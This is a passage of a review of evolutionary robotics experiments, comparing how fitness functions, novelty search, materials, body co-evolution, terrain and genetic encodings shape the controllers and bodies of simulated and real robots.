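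In *Evolution of Homing Navigation in a Real Mobile Robot*, Floreano and Mondada then lifted some of the constraints on how the robots interacted with their surroundings. The robots evolved to find a battery charger and return to it periodically.

### The fitness function against the training environment

Floreano and Mondada used one fitness function in one corridor. Wales, Wells and Meeden, in *Nature versus Nurture in Evolutionary Computation*, varied both. They evolved controllers for a simulated Khepera that had to drive through a labyrinth, a winding passage without branches. The three fitness functions were:

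- Sensory state: the product of speed, straightness and centredness, with a deduction for collisions. Centredness is high when the sensors on both sides give equal readings.
- Behavioural expression: speed and straightness, with the same deduction.
- Task achievement: the share of the labyrinth that the robot covers.

One training labyrinth had only right-angled turns, another added a dead end, and a third had turns of many angles and passages of uneven width. Wales and colleagues ran each of the nine combinations four times, with 30 controllers and 300 generations per run. They then tested the best controller from each run four times in every labyrinth, for 432 tests in all. A test counted as a success if the robot travelled the entire path.

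Success depended on both the fitness function and the training labyrinth. Controllers evolved for speed and straightness succeeded in most tests only if they had trained in the labyrinth with many angles. Those controllers did well in all three labyrinths, including the one with the dead end, which they had never encountered. Robots trained with the same fitness function but only right-angled turns often turned around at a bend and drove back and forth along a single straight stretch. Wales and colleagues suggest that right angles allow a robot to make a fixed turn without using its sensors, whereas varied angles force it to use them while turning.

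Robots that had evolved to cover ground succeeded consistently only in the labyrinth with right angles. In the other labyrinths they often got stuck in corners. They also tended to weave down the corridors, which took them through more squares of the grid that the program used to measure coverage.

The sensory and behavioural functions differ mainly in the centredness term, so comparing them shows what one extra term can do. Wales and colleagues had assumed that a robot with equal readings on both sides was driving well. That holds in a straight corridor with parallel walls but not at a dead end. Controllers evolved with this term rarely completed a labyrinth. The best group, trained among right angles, did equally well in all three labyrinths, but all its successes came from one of its four controllers.

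Wales and colleagues conclude that a fitness function of intermediate detail works best when the training environment is reasonably complex. They ran each combination only four times and did no statistical tests, so the ranking of the three functions could easily change in a larger experiment. They also found hints that coverage produces more robust controllers with a larger population and much longer training in more complex environments, so the ranking may also depend on population size and training length. The switch from failure to success with the same fitness function is better supported, because the way the robots turned also visibly changed.

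### Deceptive objectives

A fitness function can identify the best solution correctly and still lead the search away from it. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal in a maze and scores higher the closer it ends to the goal, but a straight line to the goal leads into a dead end. A robot that stops there is at a local maximum, because its descendants would have to turn back and end farther away before they could score higher.

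Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable amount of time. The objective is the experimenter's goal, and the objective function measures progress towards it. The definition is deliberately informal and depends on the algorithm as well as the function. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that the encoding and the mutation rule also shape the landscape, but they blame the objective function because it does not reward the intermediate steps.

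Experimenters often reward intermediate steps separately, as in the incremental fitness functions described by Nelson and colleagues, but they must know the steps in advance. Other methods keep the population diverse, for instance by making similar designs compete mainly with each other, though the objective still guides the search. Novelty search does not use the objective to choose parents.

### How novelty search works

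Novelty search scores a robot by how much its behaviour differs from behaviours the search has already produced.

1. The program tests each robot and records a description of its behaviour. In the maze, this is the point where the robot ends.
2. It finds the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier robots.
3. It averages the distances to them:

   ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

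   where x is the new robot and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours.
4. If ρ(x) exceeds a threshold, the program adds the robot to the archive.
5. It breeds from the robots with the highest ρ.

In the maze, dist is the squared distance between the points where two robots end. With k = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours end 1, 2 and 3 units away scores (1 + 4 + 9)/3, or about 4.7. A robot that ends 10 units from each of its three nearest neighbours scores 100, even if it is farther from the goal.

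Lehman and Stanley removed the measure of progress but kept selection, so ρ is, strictly speaking, still a fitness function. Unlike most fitness functions, it changes during the run. A behaviour scores well when it first appears but badly once many robots show it, so the population has no fixed landscape to climb and Rudolph's convergence proofs do not apply.

Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search differs from trying every possible controller. Infinitely many networks are possible, but walls and physics limit where a robot can end up, and many networks lead to the same place. They combined novelty search with NEAT, an algorithm that begins with small neural networks and gradually adds neurons and connections, so the search tends to exhaust simple behaviours before it reaches complicated ones.

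### Novelty against distance in a maze

Lehman and Stanley's maze experiment kept the robot, the encoding and all NEAT settings the same and changed only the score. One version of the program rewarded novelty. Another used the fitness function f = b − d, where d is the final distance from the goal and b is a constant that keeps the score positive. A third gave each robot a random score. A run succeeded if a robot ended within five units of the goal before the program had tested 250,000 robots.

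| Maze | Novelty | Distance to goal | Random score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with outer wall opened | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not reported |

A later passage in the paper gives four successes instead of three for distance in the hard maze, which doesn't change the comparison. In the medium maze, both methods succeeded in every run, but novelty search averaged 18,274 tests and distance-based search averaged 56,334.

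A robot that reaches the goal gets the highest possible score under f, so f correctly ranks successful robots above the rest. In the hard maze, however, selecting on f produced such robots no more often than random selection did. All three versions of the program searched the same space of genotypes, and novelty search regularly found successful ones. Selecting on f therefore failed because of the route the distance score made the population take through that space.

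The evolved networks also differed in size, although neither score depends on it. In the medium maze, solutions averaged 67 connections under the distance score and 25 under novelty. Part of the difference may come from run length, since NEAT adds connections over time and runs under the distance score took about three times as long.

Novelty search depended heavily on the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of them, so that a robot could wander into the empty space outside, success fell from 39 runs out of 40 to 5 out of 100, which was not significantly better than with the distance score. The robot, the algorithm and the measure of behaviour were unchanged. But a robot outside could now end somewhere new by heading in a slightly different direction, without learning anything about corridors. In the closed maze, the outer wall had blocked these easy forms of novelty.

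### Novelty against distance on two legs

For a harder test, Lehman and Stanley used a simulated two-legged robot with six powered joint movements, whose only sensors were a contact sensor in each foot. The fitness function was the squared distance it travelled in 15 seconds. Most random controllers make the robot fall at once. A robot that swings its legs rhythmically may fall sooner than one that topples forward, so selection for distance can discard the rhythm needed for walking.

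Novelty search compared the robots' behaviour by the position of their centre of mass at each second. In 50 runs per condition, the best robots travelled 4.04 m on average under novelty search and 2.88 m under the distance score, a statistically significant difference. The best single gait covered 13.7 m under novelty search and 6.8 m under the distance score. The experiment had no fixed threshold for success, but 80% of the novelty runs produced a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the distance runs ended with a gait of fewer than four steps.

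Results also varied more under novelty than under distance, with standard deviations of 2.57 m and 1.04 m, so a single run with novelty could still do worse than one with distance.

This comparison is less controlled than the maze experiment, where both scores used only the robot's final position. In the walking experiment, the novelty score used 15 positions, while the distance score used only the total displacement. Lehman and Stanley argue that including the extra positions in the fitness function would have favoured a particular style of walking. That may well be true, but novelty search's advantage could still come partly from the extra information.

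Novelty search also does not win on every walking task. *Measuring NEAT Performance on a Variably Deceptive Bipedal Walking Task*, a student paper, reports that NEAT with an ordinary objective beat novelty search by a wide margin in every experiment. The paper has not been peer reviewed, so it is weaker evidence than Lehman and Stanley's experiment, which had 50 runs per condition, but it is a reason not to generalise from their biped to others.

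### Is a measure of behaviour a hidden objective?

The experimenter has to choose how to measure behaviour, and that choice may reintroduce the objective. Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour by its final position, in a task where the goal was to reach a particular position. They acknowledge that the measure biases the search, and write that it should capture the kinds of behaviour the experimenter hopes to distinguish.

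The position of the goal does not appear in ρ, so moving the goal to another corner would not change any robot's novelty score. If the objection is that the measure points towards the goal, it is therefore wrong for this maze. Four of the robot's sensors registered the goal's direction, and the program checked whether each robot had reached it, but the choice of parents did not depend on closeness to the goal.

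The objection is stronger if it means that the measure determines which differences count, and therefore which intermediate steps survive. Lehman and Stanley tested this in the hard maze by changing only the measure.

The first experiment made the measure of behaviour coarser by laying a grid over the maze and treating all robots that ended in the same square as identical. It tested 24 versions of the grid, from 2 by 2 squares upwards, with 40 runs each. Only four of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 tests, twice the earlier limit. The 4 by 4 grid, which distinguishes just 16 behaviours, was the slowest. It needed about 117,000 tests on average, roughly three times as many as exact positions.

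Next they made the measure more detailed, recording up to 200 positions along the robot's path instead of only the last. With 200 positions, the description has 400 numbers, and far more behaviours count as different. The search still found the goal consistently, with no significant loss of performance, even though it could have produced endless variations of the same route.

The final experiment described each robot's behaviour only by its distance from the goal, so a robot scored well for ending at an unusual distance, whether near or far. This solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs, which was better than rewarding closeness itself but far worse than the 39 successes with exact positions. The measure treats two robots in opposite parts of the maze as identical if they are equally far from the goal. A robot that has found the right corridor can therefore score poorly because another robot ended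 in a dead end at the same distance.

The measure of behaviour is an assumption about the task, and a bad measure can ruin the search. In this maze, it had to separate the places a robot passes through on the way to the goal, but it did not need to be precise, since both 16 squares and 400 coordinates did that. Almost any measure of position would do the same in a maze. For grasping or walking, it is less obvious which differences matter, and the experimenter may need to know more about the solution.

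Kistemaker and Whiteson, in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, looked for a general rule to predict when a change of measure will help. They hypothesised that this depends on how the change affects the behaviours and a quantity they called descendant fitness probability, which is how likely a genotype's descendants are to reach a certain fitness. Experiments in artificial domains and deceptive mazes supported their hypotheses. On this account, an experimenter cannot judge a measure from the task alone, because its value depends partly on what mutation can produce from the robots it preserves.

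Novelty search may in turn affect what mutation produces. *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* argues that the changing set of behaviours used for comparison helps to create and maintain high evolvability, a genotype's capacity to give rise to new or useful variants. This is probably because a lineage whose offspring all behave alike soon stops being novel. The strength of the effect depends on how evolvability is measured. *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search* (2023) proposes a definition that also includes the offspring's evolvability, since a genotype with varied offspring may still lead to a dead end one generation later.

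### Novelty combined with an objective

*Beyond black-box optimization*, a review of selection methods in evolutionary robotics, distinguishes goal refiners, which change the definition of a good solution, from process helpers, which only help the search. The centredness term of Wales and colleagues was a goal refiner, because it changed which robots counted as good. A reward for novelty can be a process helper, because it leaves the test for reaching the goal unchanged but changes the chance that some robot will pass it.

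Selecting for novelty alone does not tend to improve a solution once it exists. In the maze, a robot that reaches the goal quickly is no more novel than one that reaches it slowly, since both end at the same point. Lehman and Stanley therefore suggest finding approximate solutions with novelty and then refining them with an objective, or rewarding both at once. They describe a 2009 replication of the maze experiment in which Jean-Baptiste Mouret used a different evolutionary algorithm. Selecting for novelty alone found solutions fastest, while combining novelty with fitness found more exact ones. MAP-Elites, a later method, divides the possible behaviours into cells and keeps the highest scorer in each.

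Combining novelty with the objective may also help when there are too many new behaviors to explore. *Evolutionary Algorithms using Combined Objective and Novelty*, another student project without peer review, tested mazes with no outer boundary. Rewarding both together was more efficient than rewarding either alone, plausibly because the objective discouraged robots from wandering into the open, which the outer wall prevented in Lehman and Stanley's closed maze.

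## Experiments that change components, bodies and surroundings

The reverse experiment keeps the fitness function fixed and changes the agent's parts, its body or the ground it moves on. Such a change can limit which designs are possible or bias which of the possible designs the search finds. To tell which happened, it helps to check whether the best design from one condition was also possible in the other. If it was possible there but the search did not find it, the change biased the search rather than ruling the design out.

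### Sensors and materials

In the 1990s, Stefano Nolfi evolved controllers for a Khepera, a small wheeled robot, to find a cylinder in a walled arena and stay close to it. The fitness score depended on how long the robot spent near the cylinder. A Khepera's infrared sensors reach only a few centimetres, and their readings vary with an object's distance and angle as well as its shape. A wall at one angle can therefore give much the same readings as a cylinder at another. When Nolfi trained neural networks to tell the two apart from single sets of readings, the networks were right for only a minority of positions.

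The evolved robots solved the task by moving. They turned away from walls, and near a cylinder they made small movements that kept bringing them back to the same place. Each movement changed the next sensor reading, so the robots avoided the limits that the sensors placed on a stationary robot, which had to classify the object from a single reading. The stationary networks and the moving robots had the same sensors, so the experiment does not show how robots with better sensors would have behaved. Such robots might have driven up to the cylinder and stopped.

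In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) varied the components available to evolution. They evolved simulated soft robots made of cubes on a grid of 1,000 cells. Muscle cubes swell and shrink rhythmically by 20% of their volume, while passive cubes move only when their neighbours push or pull them. The fitness function was the distance the robot's centre of mass moved in ten cycles. The researchers added one material at a time and did 35 runs of 1,000 generations with each set of materials.

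| Materials available | Typical gaits | Effect of the added material on distance |
|---|---|---|
| One muscle | Jumping and bouncing | – |
| The same, plus soft passive tissue | More complex jumps, and an L-shaped body that bends like a hinge | Significant gain |
| The same, plus a second muscle that shrinks when the first swells | Most of the gaits seen in the study | Significant gain |
| The same, plus stiff passive tissue | A few more, such as a gallop on legs with bone-like supports | No significant change |

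With only one muscle, every active cube swells at the same moment, so one part of the body cannot actively push while another pulls back. Adding a second muscle removed this limit. Stiff tissue also made new gaits possible, but evolution rarely used them, so making a design possible does not guarantee that the search will use it. Cheney and colleagues always added the materials in the same order, so their results do not show how much depended on the number of materials and how much on the kind. A second muscle might have helped just as much without the soft tissue.

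In the same system, the researchers also changed the fitness function by multiplying distance by a penalty for the number of cubes, muscle cubes or joins between cubes. Under the first penalty, for instance, a robot that filled 400 of the 1,000 cells kept 60% of its distance. With all four materials and no penalty, no run ended with a robot that jumped or bounced, although these were the usual gaits when the only material was one type of muscle. They reappeared in runs with penalties. Jumping was possible throughout, and whether it evolved depended on both the materials and the fitness function.

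A body's material can also determine whether it can do a task at all. In *Evolving Soft Robots in Tight Spaces*, Cheney, Bongard and Lipson (2015) point out that a soft robot can pass through a small opening that would stop a rigid one.

### Bodies that evolve together with their controllers

Pagliuca and Nolfi (2020), in *The Dynamic of Body and Brain Co-Evolution*, used two simulated robots that are standard test problems in machine learning. The Walker2D has two legs under an upright torso, and the Halfcheetah has one leg at each end of a horizontal torso. Both earned a reward for their speed towards a target. The Halfcheetah also lost points for joints at the end of their range, and both lost points for moving joints unrealistically fast. There were three conditions, each with 20 runs:

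- Fixed: the body keeps its hand-designed measurements and only the controller evolves.
- Co-evolved: the lengths and thicknesses of the body parts and the ranges of the joints evolve along with the controller, within 20% of the hand-designed values.
- Pre-evolved: the robot starts with a body from the best co-evolved robots, which stays the same while a new controller evolves.

The co-evolved robots performed significantly better than those in the other two conditions. The pre-evolved bodies did no better than the hand-designed ones. If the advantage of co-evolution had come from finding a better body, robots that started with that body should have kept the advantage.

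Each pre-evolved body came from a robot that had already performed well, so a good controller for it existed. The new search used the same type of network with the same number of connections, so it could in principle have found that controller, but it usually found a worse one. Fixing the body therefore biased the search by making the good controller harder to reach without ruling it out. Pagliuca and Nolfi attribute this to the loss of mutual adjustment between body and controller. For example, a slightly longer shin might suit the current stride, and a slightly slower stride might then suit the longer shin. If the shin has its final length from the start, the controller has to reach the same end point without those intermediate steps.

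A second experiment let evolution change the robots' bodies much more. The robots began as straight chains of 7 or 13 identical segments, and evolution could change each segment's length and thickness by half and its resting angle by up to 135 degrees. The chains evolved into bodies with walking legs and parts for support and balance. Co-evolution again beat the pre-evolved bodies.

Body quality can still matter despite these results. *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* (2024), which studies soft robots with internal skeletons, compares 64 evolved designs with 64 random ones from the start of the run. With equivalent training, the evolved designs performed far better. The two studies used different baselines, and an evolved body may be far better than a random one yet no better than an engineer's existing design that differs from it by at most 20%.

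Pagliuca and Nolfi also found that the bodies kept changing at an almost constant rate throughout the run. Mertan and Cheney's populations settled too soon on one body, possibly because their controllers did not fit new ones. Pagliuca and Nolfi conclude that whether changes to the body cause this problem depends on the model. One reason may be the size of the changes, since lengthening a leg by a few per cent probably disrupts a controller less than adding or removing a whole block.

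### Limits on how far a body may change

A designer can also set how much of the body evolution may alter. In *Co-design of Embodied Neural Intelligence via Constrained Evolution*, Wang, Benes and colleagues (2022) start with a legged creature designed by a user. Evolution can change the measurements of its parts within bounds, but not their arrangement. One neural network learns to control all 150 variants in a generation, and training continues from that network in the next generation. The reward combines speed with staying upright, facing forward and saving energy.

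| What could change | Bound | Final reward, as a share of the original creature's |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | ±10% | 132% |
| Whole body | ±20% | 151% |
| Everything except the torso | 40% | 162% |
| Torso only | 40% | 127% |

The first two rows describe one creature, and the last two describe another. The first creature earned a higher reward under the wider bound, which suggests that the narrower bound restricted it. But its measurements changed by only about 3% on average when 10% was allowed, so the bound can have restricted only some of them. For the second creature, changes to the legs seem to have mattered more than changes to the torso.

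In a further test with a bound of 20%, a creature whose whole body could evolve reached 228% of its original reward after 35 generations, while the same creature with a fixed torso reached 253%. Every body available in the second case was also available in the first, so fixing the torso cannot have raised the highest achievable reward. Either it made the search easier, perhaps because fewer measurements had to be adjusted, or the difference was due to chance. Wang and colleagues give one result per condition, without repeated runs or statistical tests.

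The figures also overstate the contribution of the body. The original creature trained for 500 rounds, while the evolving creatures added 35 rounds in every generation, or 1,225 after 35 generations. The original creature's training stopped once its reward had levelled off, which reduces this problem, but no control group trained for longer with an unchanged body. The paper's abstract gives a 50% improvement for changes of 10%, whereas the results give 32%.

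### Bodies that change during the test

*How morphological development can guide evolution* (Kriegman, Cheney and Bongard, 2017) studies the effect of letting a robot's body change during its ten-second lifetime. The simulated soft robots consist of 48 cubes, and their fitness is the distance they travel over flat ground. In one condition, the genotype sets each cube's resting size and the timing of its pulses, and both stay the same throughout the test. In the other, the genotype sets a starting and a final value for each, and the robot changes steadily from one to the other on a fixed schedule, regardless of its surroundings.

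Runs with changing robots and runs with unchanging ones both produced two main types of robot. One type trots or gallops at less than one body length per second, and the other rolls at five or six. After 10,000 generations, the rolling type had evolved in 25 of the 30 runs with changing robots and 6 of the 30 with unchanging ones.

Kriegman and colleagues tested whether the changing robots were faster because changing shape helps a robot to move. They took the best evolved robots and froze each one in the form it had at birth. The robots' median speed fell only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those frozen robots were all possible designs in the condition without change, yet most runs in that condition missed the rolling type, so the lack of change biased the search rather than limiting which designs were possible.

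Ancestry records suggest how changing shape during life helped produce the fast robots. Rolling over once carries a robot forward one body length, but a walking robot usually cannot continue after it falls over. If its shape is constant, a tendency to roll can ruin most of the test. A robot that changes shape can walk for nearly ten seconds and roll over at the very end, which adds distance and takes away almost no walking time. The first ancestors that rolled did so late in life. Their descendants rolled earlier and earlier, until the best robots rolled from birth and their bodies hardly changed during life.

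The benefit of change during life has limits. At the highest mutation rate tested, where the search for unchanging robots was practically random, evolution found the fast type about as quickly with unchanging robots as with changing ones. The best settings with change still produced significantly faster robots in the end. In a different system with rigid bodies and neural networks, change during life did not always help evolution.

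### How a body can do the controller's work

Rolling robots need little control. When Kriegman and colleagues applied 1,000 successive random mutations to the controllers of their best robots, the rolling robots kept most of their speed, while the first mutation usually stopped the walking robots. Many patterns of pulses will make a round body roll, but a walking body needs its legs to push in the right order. The round shape therefore replaces coordination that the controller would otherwise have to provide. Mutations to the body, however, quickly stopped both types.

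Standing is another example. A body is passively stable if it can stand with its motors off, which requires its centre of mass to lie above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. A robot on four widely spaced legs meets this condition easily, but one on two narrow feet may need a controller that continually detects and corrects small tilts. If the body is passively stable, its controller can learn to walk without first learning to balance.

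In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of contribution. Their simulated animals have a round head and up to ten limbs, and the available parts allow about 10¹⁸ different bodies. Each new body starts with an untrained controller, which trains for five million time steps. The body's fitness is its performance at the end of training. The program holds tournaments of four and mutates copies of the winners. Each evolutionary run tests about 4,000 bodies.

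Over the generations, a growing share of the bodies could stand without control, although the fitness function has no term for stability. A test ended as soon as an animal's head dropped below half its original height, so an animal that fell could earn no more reward. Gupta and colleagues used the same threshold to decide whether a body was passively stable. Selection for stability therefore came at least partly from this stopping rule.

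Gupta and colleagues also report that without that rule, almost all the animals immediately fell down and moved like snakes. They give no figures for this comparison, but it suggests that a single rule outside the fitness function determined whether walking evolved.

The evolved bodies also used less energy for what they achieved. Gupta and colleagues measured this by the cost of work,

C = E / (Mgr),

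where E is the sum of the forces that the joints apply, M is the body's mass, g is gravity and r is the reward. A low value means that the body achieves much with little effort, for example because its legs swing forward partly under their own weight. Selection compared only progress at the task. The controllers, however, did learn with a very small penalty for effort. And because r appears in the denominator, a body that earns more reward with the same effort automatically gets a lower cost. The reported link between low cost and high fitness is therefore partly built into the measure.

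Gupta and colleagues also found that bodies which need less energy learn faster, and that evolution favours fast-learning bodies even when learning speed is not rewarded. They propose that efficient, stable bodies are easier to control. This is plausible, but their evidence is a correlation across evolved bodies. The experiment did not vary a body's stability while keeping its other properties the same.

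### The same score on different ground

Gupta and colleagues evolved animals in three environments, with three runs in each. The first was flat, and the second had hills, steps and rubble in a new arrangement for every test. In the third, the animals had to push a box to a goal across the same kind of rough ground. The flat and rough environments used the same reward for forward movement, but the box task used a different one, so only the comparison between flat and rough ground shows the effect of the surroundings alone.

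Artificial animals that evolved on rough ground were longer and lower, and filled more of the space around them. Flat ground favoured widely spaced limbs that could swing freely. Many animals there had a single limb on the head, which broke their falls and pushed them forward. On rough ground, they often had a symmetrical pair instead, which made them steadier and easier to steer. The box task produced pincer-like arms that reached forward.

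Gupta and colleagues then took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained new controllers for them on eight other tasks, such as climbing a slope, avoiding obstacles and moving a ball. Bodies from the box task beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight. Bodies from rough ground beat those from flat ground on five of the six tasks that tested agility and stability, but were about equal at handling objects. The differences grew when the controllers had only a fifth of the training time. Since every controller started from scratch, the differences came from the bodies. The original score on flat ground alone would not have revealed them.

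*Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* also compares designs evolved on different terrain under the same fitness function, forward movement. Selection on flat ground produced snake-like bodies with two joints, while the best designs on ground with small, closely spaced potholes were longer and more complex.

Miras, Ferrante and Eiben (2020), in *Environmental influences on evolvable robots*, examined which features depend on the surroundings. They built simulated robots from up to 15 modules and evolved them on either a flat floor or one tilted by 5 degrees. Both floors used the same fitness function, which rewarded speed in one direction (uphill on the tilted floor). Robots that moved backwards scored a tenth of their negative speed, and robots that did not move scored −0.1. They did 20 runs of 100 generations on each floor.

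| Trait | Flat floor | Tilted floor |
|---|---|---|
| Usual gait | Rolling | Rowing or dragging |
| Number of modules | More | Fewer |
| Shape | Long and narrow | More even in length and width |
| Limbs, relative to the possible number | Fewer | More |
| Working joints, relative to the possible number | More | Fewer |
| Position of the head | Tips over | Stays more level |
| Symmetry | No significant difference | No significant difference |
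| Rhythm of the joints | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Robots on the tilted floor were about three times slower than those on the flat floor. In the early generations, many were tiny and hardly moved, because trying to climb risked falling down the slope. Miras and colleagues describe this as a local optimum, which the populations later left. On the flat floor, a robot that tipped over could keep rolling, so poor balance did little harm.

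A third group spent 50 seconds on each floor. Their bodies resembled those from the tilted floor, but on each floor they moved only about half as fast as robots evolved for that floor alone. Miras and colleagues suggest that the bodies are similar because the tilted floor, which is more difficult, selects more strongly, or because the bodies that evolve on it work in more places. An earlier test supports the second explanation. Robots from the tilted floor could still move in the right direction on the flat one, whereas most robots from the flat floor fell down the slope.

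The order in which robots encounter different surroundings also affects what evolves. In *The impact of environmental history on evolved robot properties*, Miras and Eiben (2019) started evolution on a flat floor and gradually tilted it to 15 degrees. The resulting robots kept traits typical of the flat floor and were very different from robots that had evolved on the slope from the start. The final surroundings and the fitness function were the same, so the difference came from a bias in the populations that started the last stage. The gradual change also led to higher fitness.

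In these experiments, the surroundings affect the body only through selection. In *Environmental Regulation Using Plasticoding for the Evolution of Robots* (Miras, Ferrante and Eiben, 2020), the surroundings also affect the body directly. One genotype can produce several bodies and controllers, and the conditions the robot meets during its life determine which it has. This plasticity improved performance and led evolution to different bodies, controllers and behaviour.

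### When different surroundings produce similar robots

If the objective dominates, agents with the same fitness function should be similar even in different surroundings. Gupta and colleagues found some similarity of this kind. In all three of their environments, agents evolved similar masses and about 16 powered joint movements, even though one environment also had a different task. The design rules may explain some of this agreement. They allowed at most ten limbs with two hinges each, so a body could have no more than 20 such movements, and every population was fairly close to that maximum.

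The strongest evidence for convergence comes from experiments that were meant to show differences. *Effects of environmental conditions on evolved robot morphologies and behavior* (Miras and Eiben, 2019) reports the finding, which surprised the researchers, that environments which look quite different to people can produce the same kinds of bodies and behaviour. Miras and colleagues later tried several more environments and write that only the flat and tilted floors led to different robots, while other very different environments produced the same type. Their published comparison of the two floors is therefore a selected case, and an account based on it alone would greatly exaggerate the effect of surroundings, which was usually small in this system.

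Robots with different parts and encodings often end up rolling or moving like snakes when the score rewards movement over flat ground. Rolling was the usual gait on the flat floor in Miras and colleagues' experiment and the fastest gait in Kriegman and colleagues' experiment. The endoskeletal robots became snake-like, and the animals that Gupta and colleagues allowed to fall also moved like snakes. This agreement suggests that the score and the flat ground together favour a small family of solutions, whatever the robot is made of. But most of Kriegman's unchanging robots never evolved a rolling gait, and one rule about falling was enough to prevent the snake-like gait in Gupta's animals.

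Convergence can also result from the encoding, if it produces some bodies more often than others. Miras and colleagues tested this possibility because most of their robots were shaped like snakes, with only one or two limbs. When they selected for new body shapes and ignored performance, the snake shape still appeared more often than others, so the encoding did favour it. They then rewarded speed together with diversity and extra limbs. The robots became more varied and grew more limbs, but moved more slowly. Miras and colleagues conclude that the snake was probably a better design for flat ground. That is a reasonable reading, but selecting for limbs as well weakens selection for speed, so the robots might have become slower even if the snake shape had no advantage.

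Another possible cause is that the search gets stuck in the same way in every environment. *Phenotypic complexity and evolvability in evolving robots* reports that soft robots with more body parts are better able to improve through mutation, yet evolution remained stuck on fairly simple, suboptimal bodies. Complex bodies depend on more genes, so mutation is more likely to alter their offspring, which gives the more robust simple bodies an advantage. This bias could produce similar robots on many kinds of ground, even if the best body for each were different. Miras and colleagues similarly suggest that one severe change of environment had no effect on the evolved robots because the task may have been so hard that the search ended on a poor local optimum.

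The environments may also have been too simple. Miras and colleagues favour this explanation for their unpublished cases, since a simulated floor exerts far fewer pressures than a natural habitat. Most experiments on evolving bodies have this weakness. *Environmental Adaptation of Robot Morphology and Control through Real-world Evolution* (2020) points out that simulators are fairly simple and cannot reproduce the richness of real interactions. Two simulated worlds can look different to a person but challenge a robot in almost the same ways.

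Similar results are good evidence of the objective's influence only if the search would have found a different body if one had been better. None of these comparisons measured how well the bodies that the search missed could have performed.

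## Experiments that change the genetic encoding

Miras and colleagues asked why so many of their robots were shaped like snakes, and the encoding was one possible cause. Other experiments test the encoding's influence directly by changing the rule that turns a genotype into a robot while keeping the task and the building blocks the same. Two encodings that can produce exactly the same robots can still differ in which designs are one mutation apart and in how many genotypes produce each design.

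### One robot in three encodings

In a hypothetical robot, the modules all lie in a row: brick, joint, core, joint, brick. The robot has one leg on each side of the core.

A direct encoding lists the modules one by one. A common version is a tree with the core at its root, where each entry gives a module's type, the module it is attached to and the side it is attached on. This robot needs five entries. A mutation that deletes the left joint also deletes the brick attached to it, so the robot loses its left leg but keeps its right one. Lengthening both legs takes two mutations.

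An L-system is a set of rewriting rules, named after Aristid Lindenmayer, who used them to model biological development. The robot can grow from a single core under two rules: a core gets a joint on each side, and a joint gets a brick on its far end. The program applies the rules to each newly added module until no rule applies or the robot reaches a size limit. A mutation changes a rule. If the joint's rule loses its brick, both legs lose their ends. If bricks acquire a rule that adds another joint, both legs grow to the size limit, alternating joints and bricks. No change to the joint's rule can lengthen only one leg, because both joints follow it.

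Luo, Stuurman and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, build robots using a CPPN, the pattern-producing network described earlier, to compute what belongs at each position. The program places the core and works outwards. At every open socket, it gives the network the position and the distance from the core. The network returns one number each for brick, joint and empty space, and the program chooses the option with the highest number. For the robot in the example, let d be the distance from the core, and suppose the network computes 3 − 2d for a joint, 0 for a brick and 2d − 5 for empty space.

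| Distance d | Joint | Brick | Empty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | joint |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 | brick |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 1 | empty |

The legs match because d is the same on both sides. A mutation can change the 5 in the formula for empty space. Changing it to 5.5 leaves the robot the same, changing it to 7 adds a brick to each leg, and changing it to 0.5 puts empty space right next to the core, so both legs vanish. A mutation that also connects the left–right coordinate to an output can make the legs differ.

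The same robot therefore has different neighbours in each encoding. Suppose one longer leg makes it move in circles, while two longer legs make it faster. The robot may then be at a local maximum under the direct encoding, which the CPPN can leave with one mutation. If the best robot has unequal legs, the direct encoding has the advantage.

### Networks of local maxima

Thomson and colleagues looked for such differences in a full locomotion task in *Understanding fitness landscapes in morpho-evolution via local optima networks*. Their simulated robots are flat figures of up to 40 circles and rectangles, each driven by its own sine wave, and they have to cross a row of gentle hills. Fitness is the distance covered, on a scale from 0 to 100. If a robot moves too slowly, its test ends early and it scores 5.

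A local optima network is a map of the local maxima that a search has visited. Each node is a local maximum, and an arrow joins two nodes if the search got from one to the other. Thomson and colleagues built theirs from 30 searches per encoding:

1. The search starts from a random robot, mutates it, and keeps any mutant that scores at least as well.
2. After 100 mutations without an improvement, it records the current robot as a local maximum. This is an estimate, since the search has tried only some of the neighbours.
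3. It applies the mutation three times at once, to jump away, and climbs again.
4. If the new maximum is at least as good as the old one, it draws an arrow and continues from there. It stops after 30 jumps without improvement, or after 100 in total.

| | Direct | L-system | CPPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local maxima recorded | 269 | 360 | 546 |
| Share of these that were too slow | 0% | about 0.3% | 34.4% |
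| Average path length between maxima | 4.37 | 6.32 | 12.66 |
| Mutations tried | 352,438 | 297,964 | 328,970 |
| Mutations accepted | 10.5% | 47.7% | 33.8% |
| Different designs tried | 165,800 | 227,411 | 147,443 |

The paper reports 0.003% for the slow robots under the L-system. This looks like a fraction with a per cent sign added by mistake, since one robot out of 360 is about 0.3%.

The L-system searches tried the most designs with the fewest mutations, and they very often ended on a robot from the top quarter of all the maxima. With the direct encoding, a jump sometimes led straight back to the maximum it started from, which never happened with the other two encodings. But when a search with the direct encoding did escape, it made larger gains than searches with either of the others.

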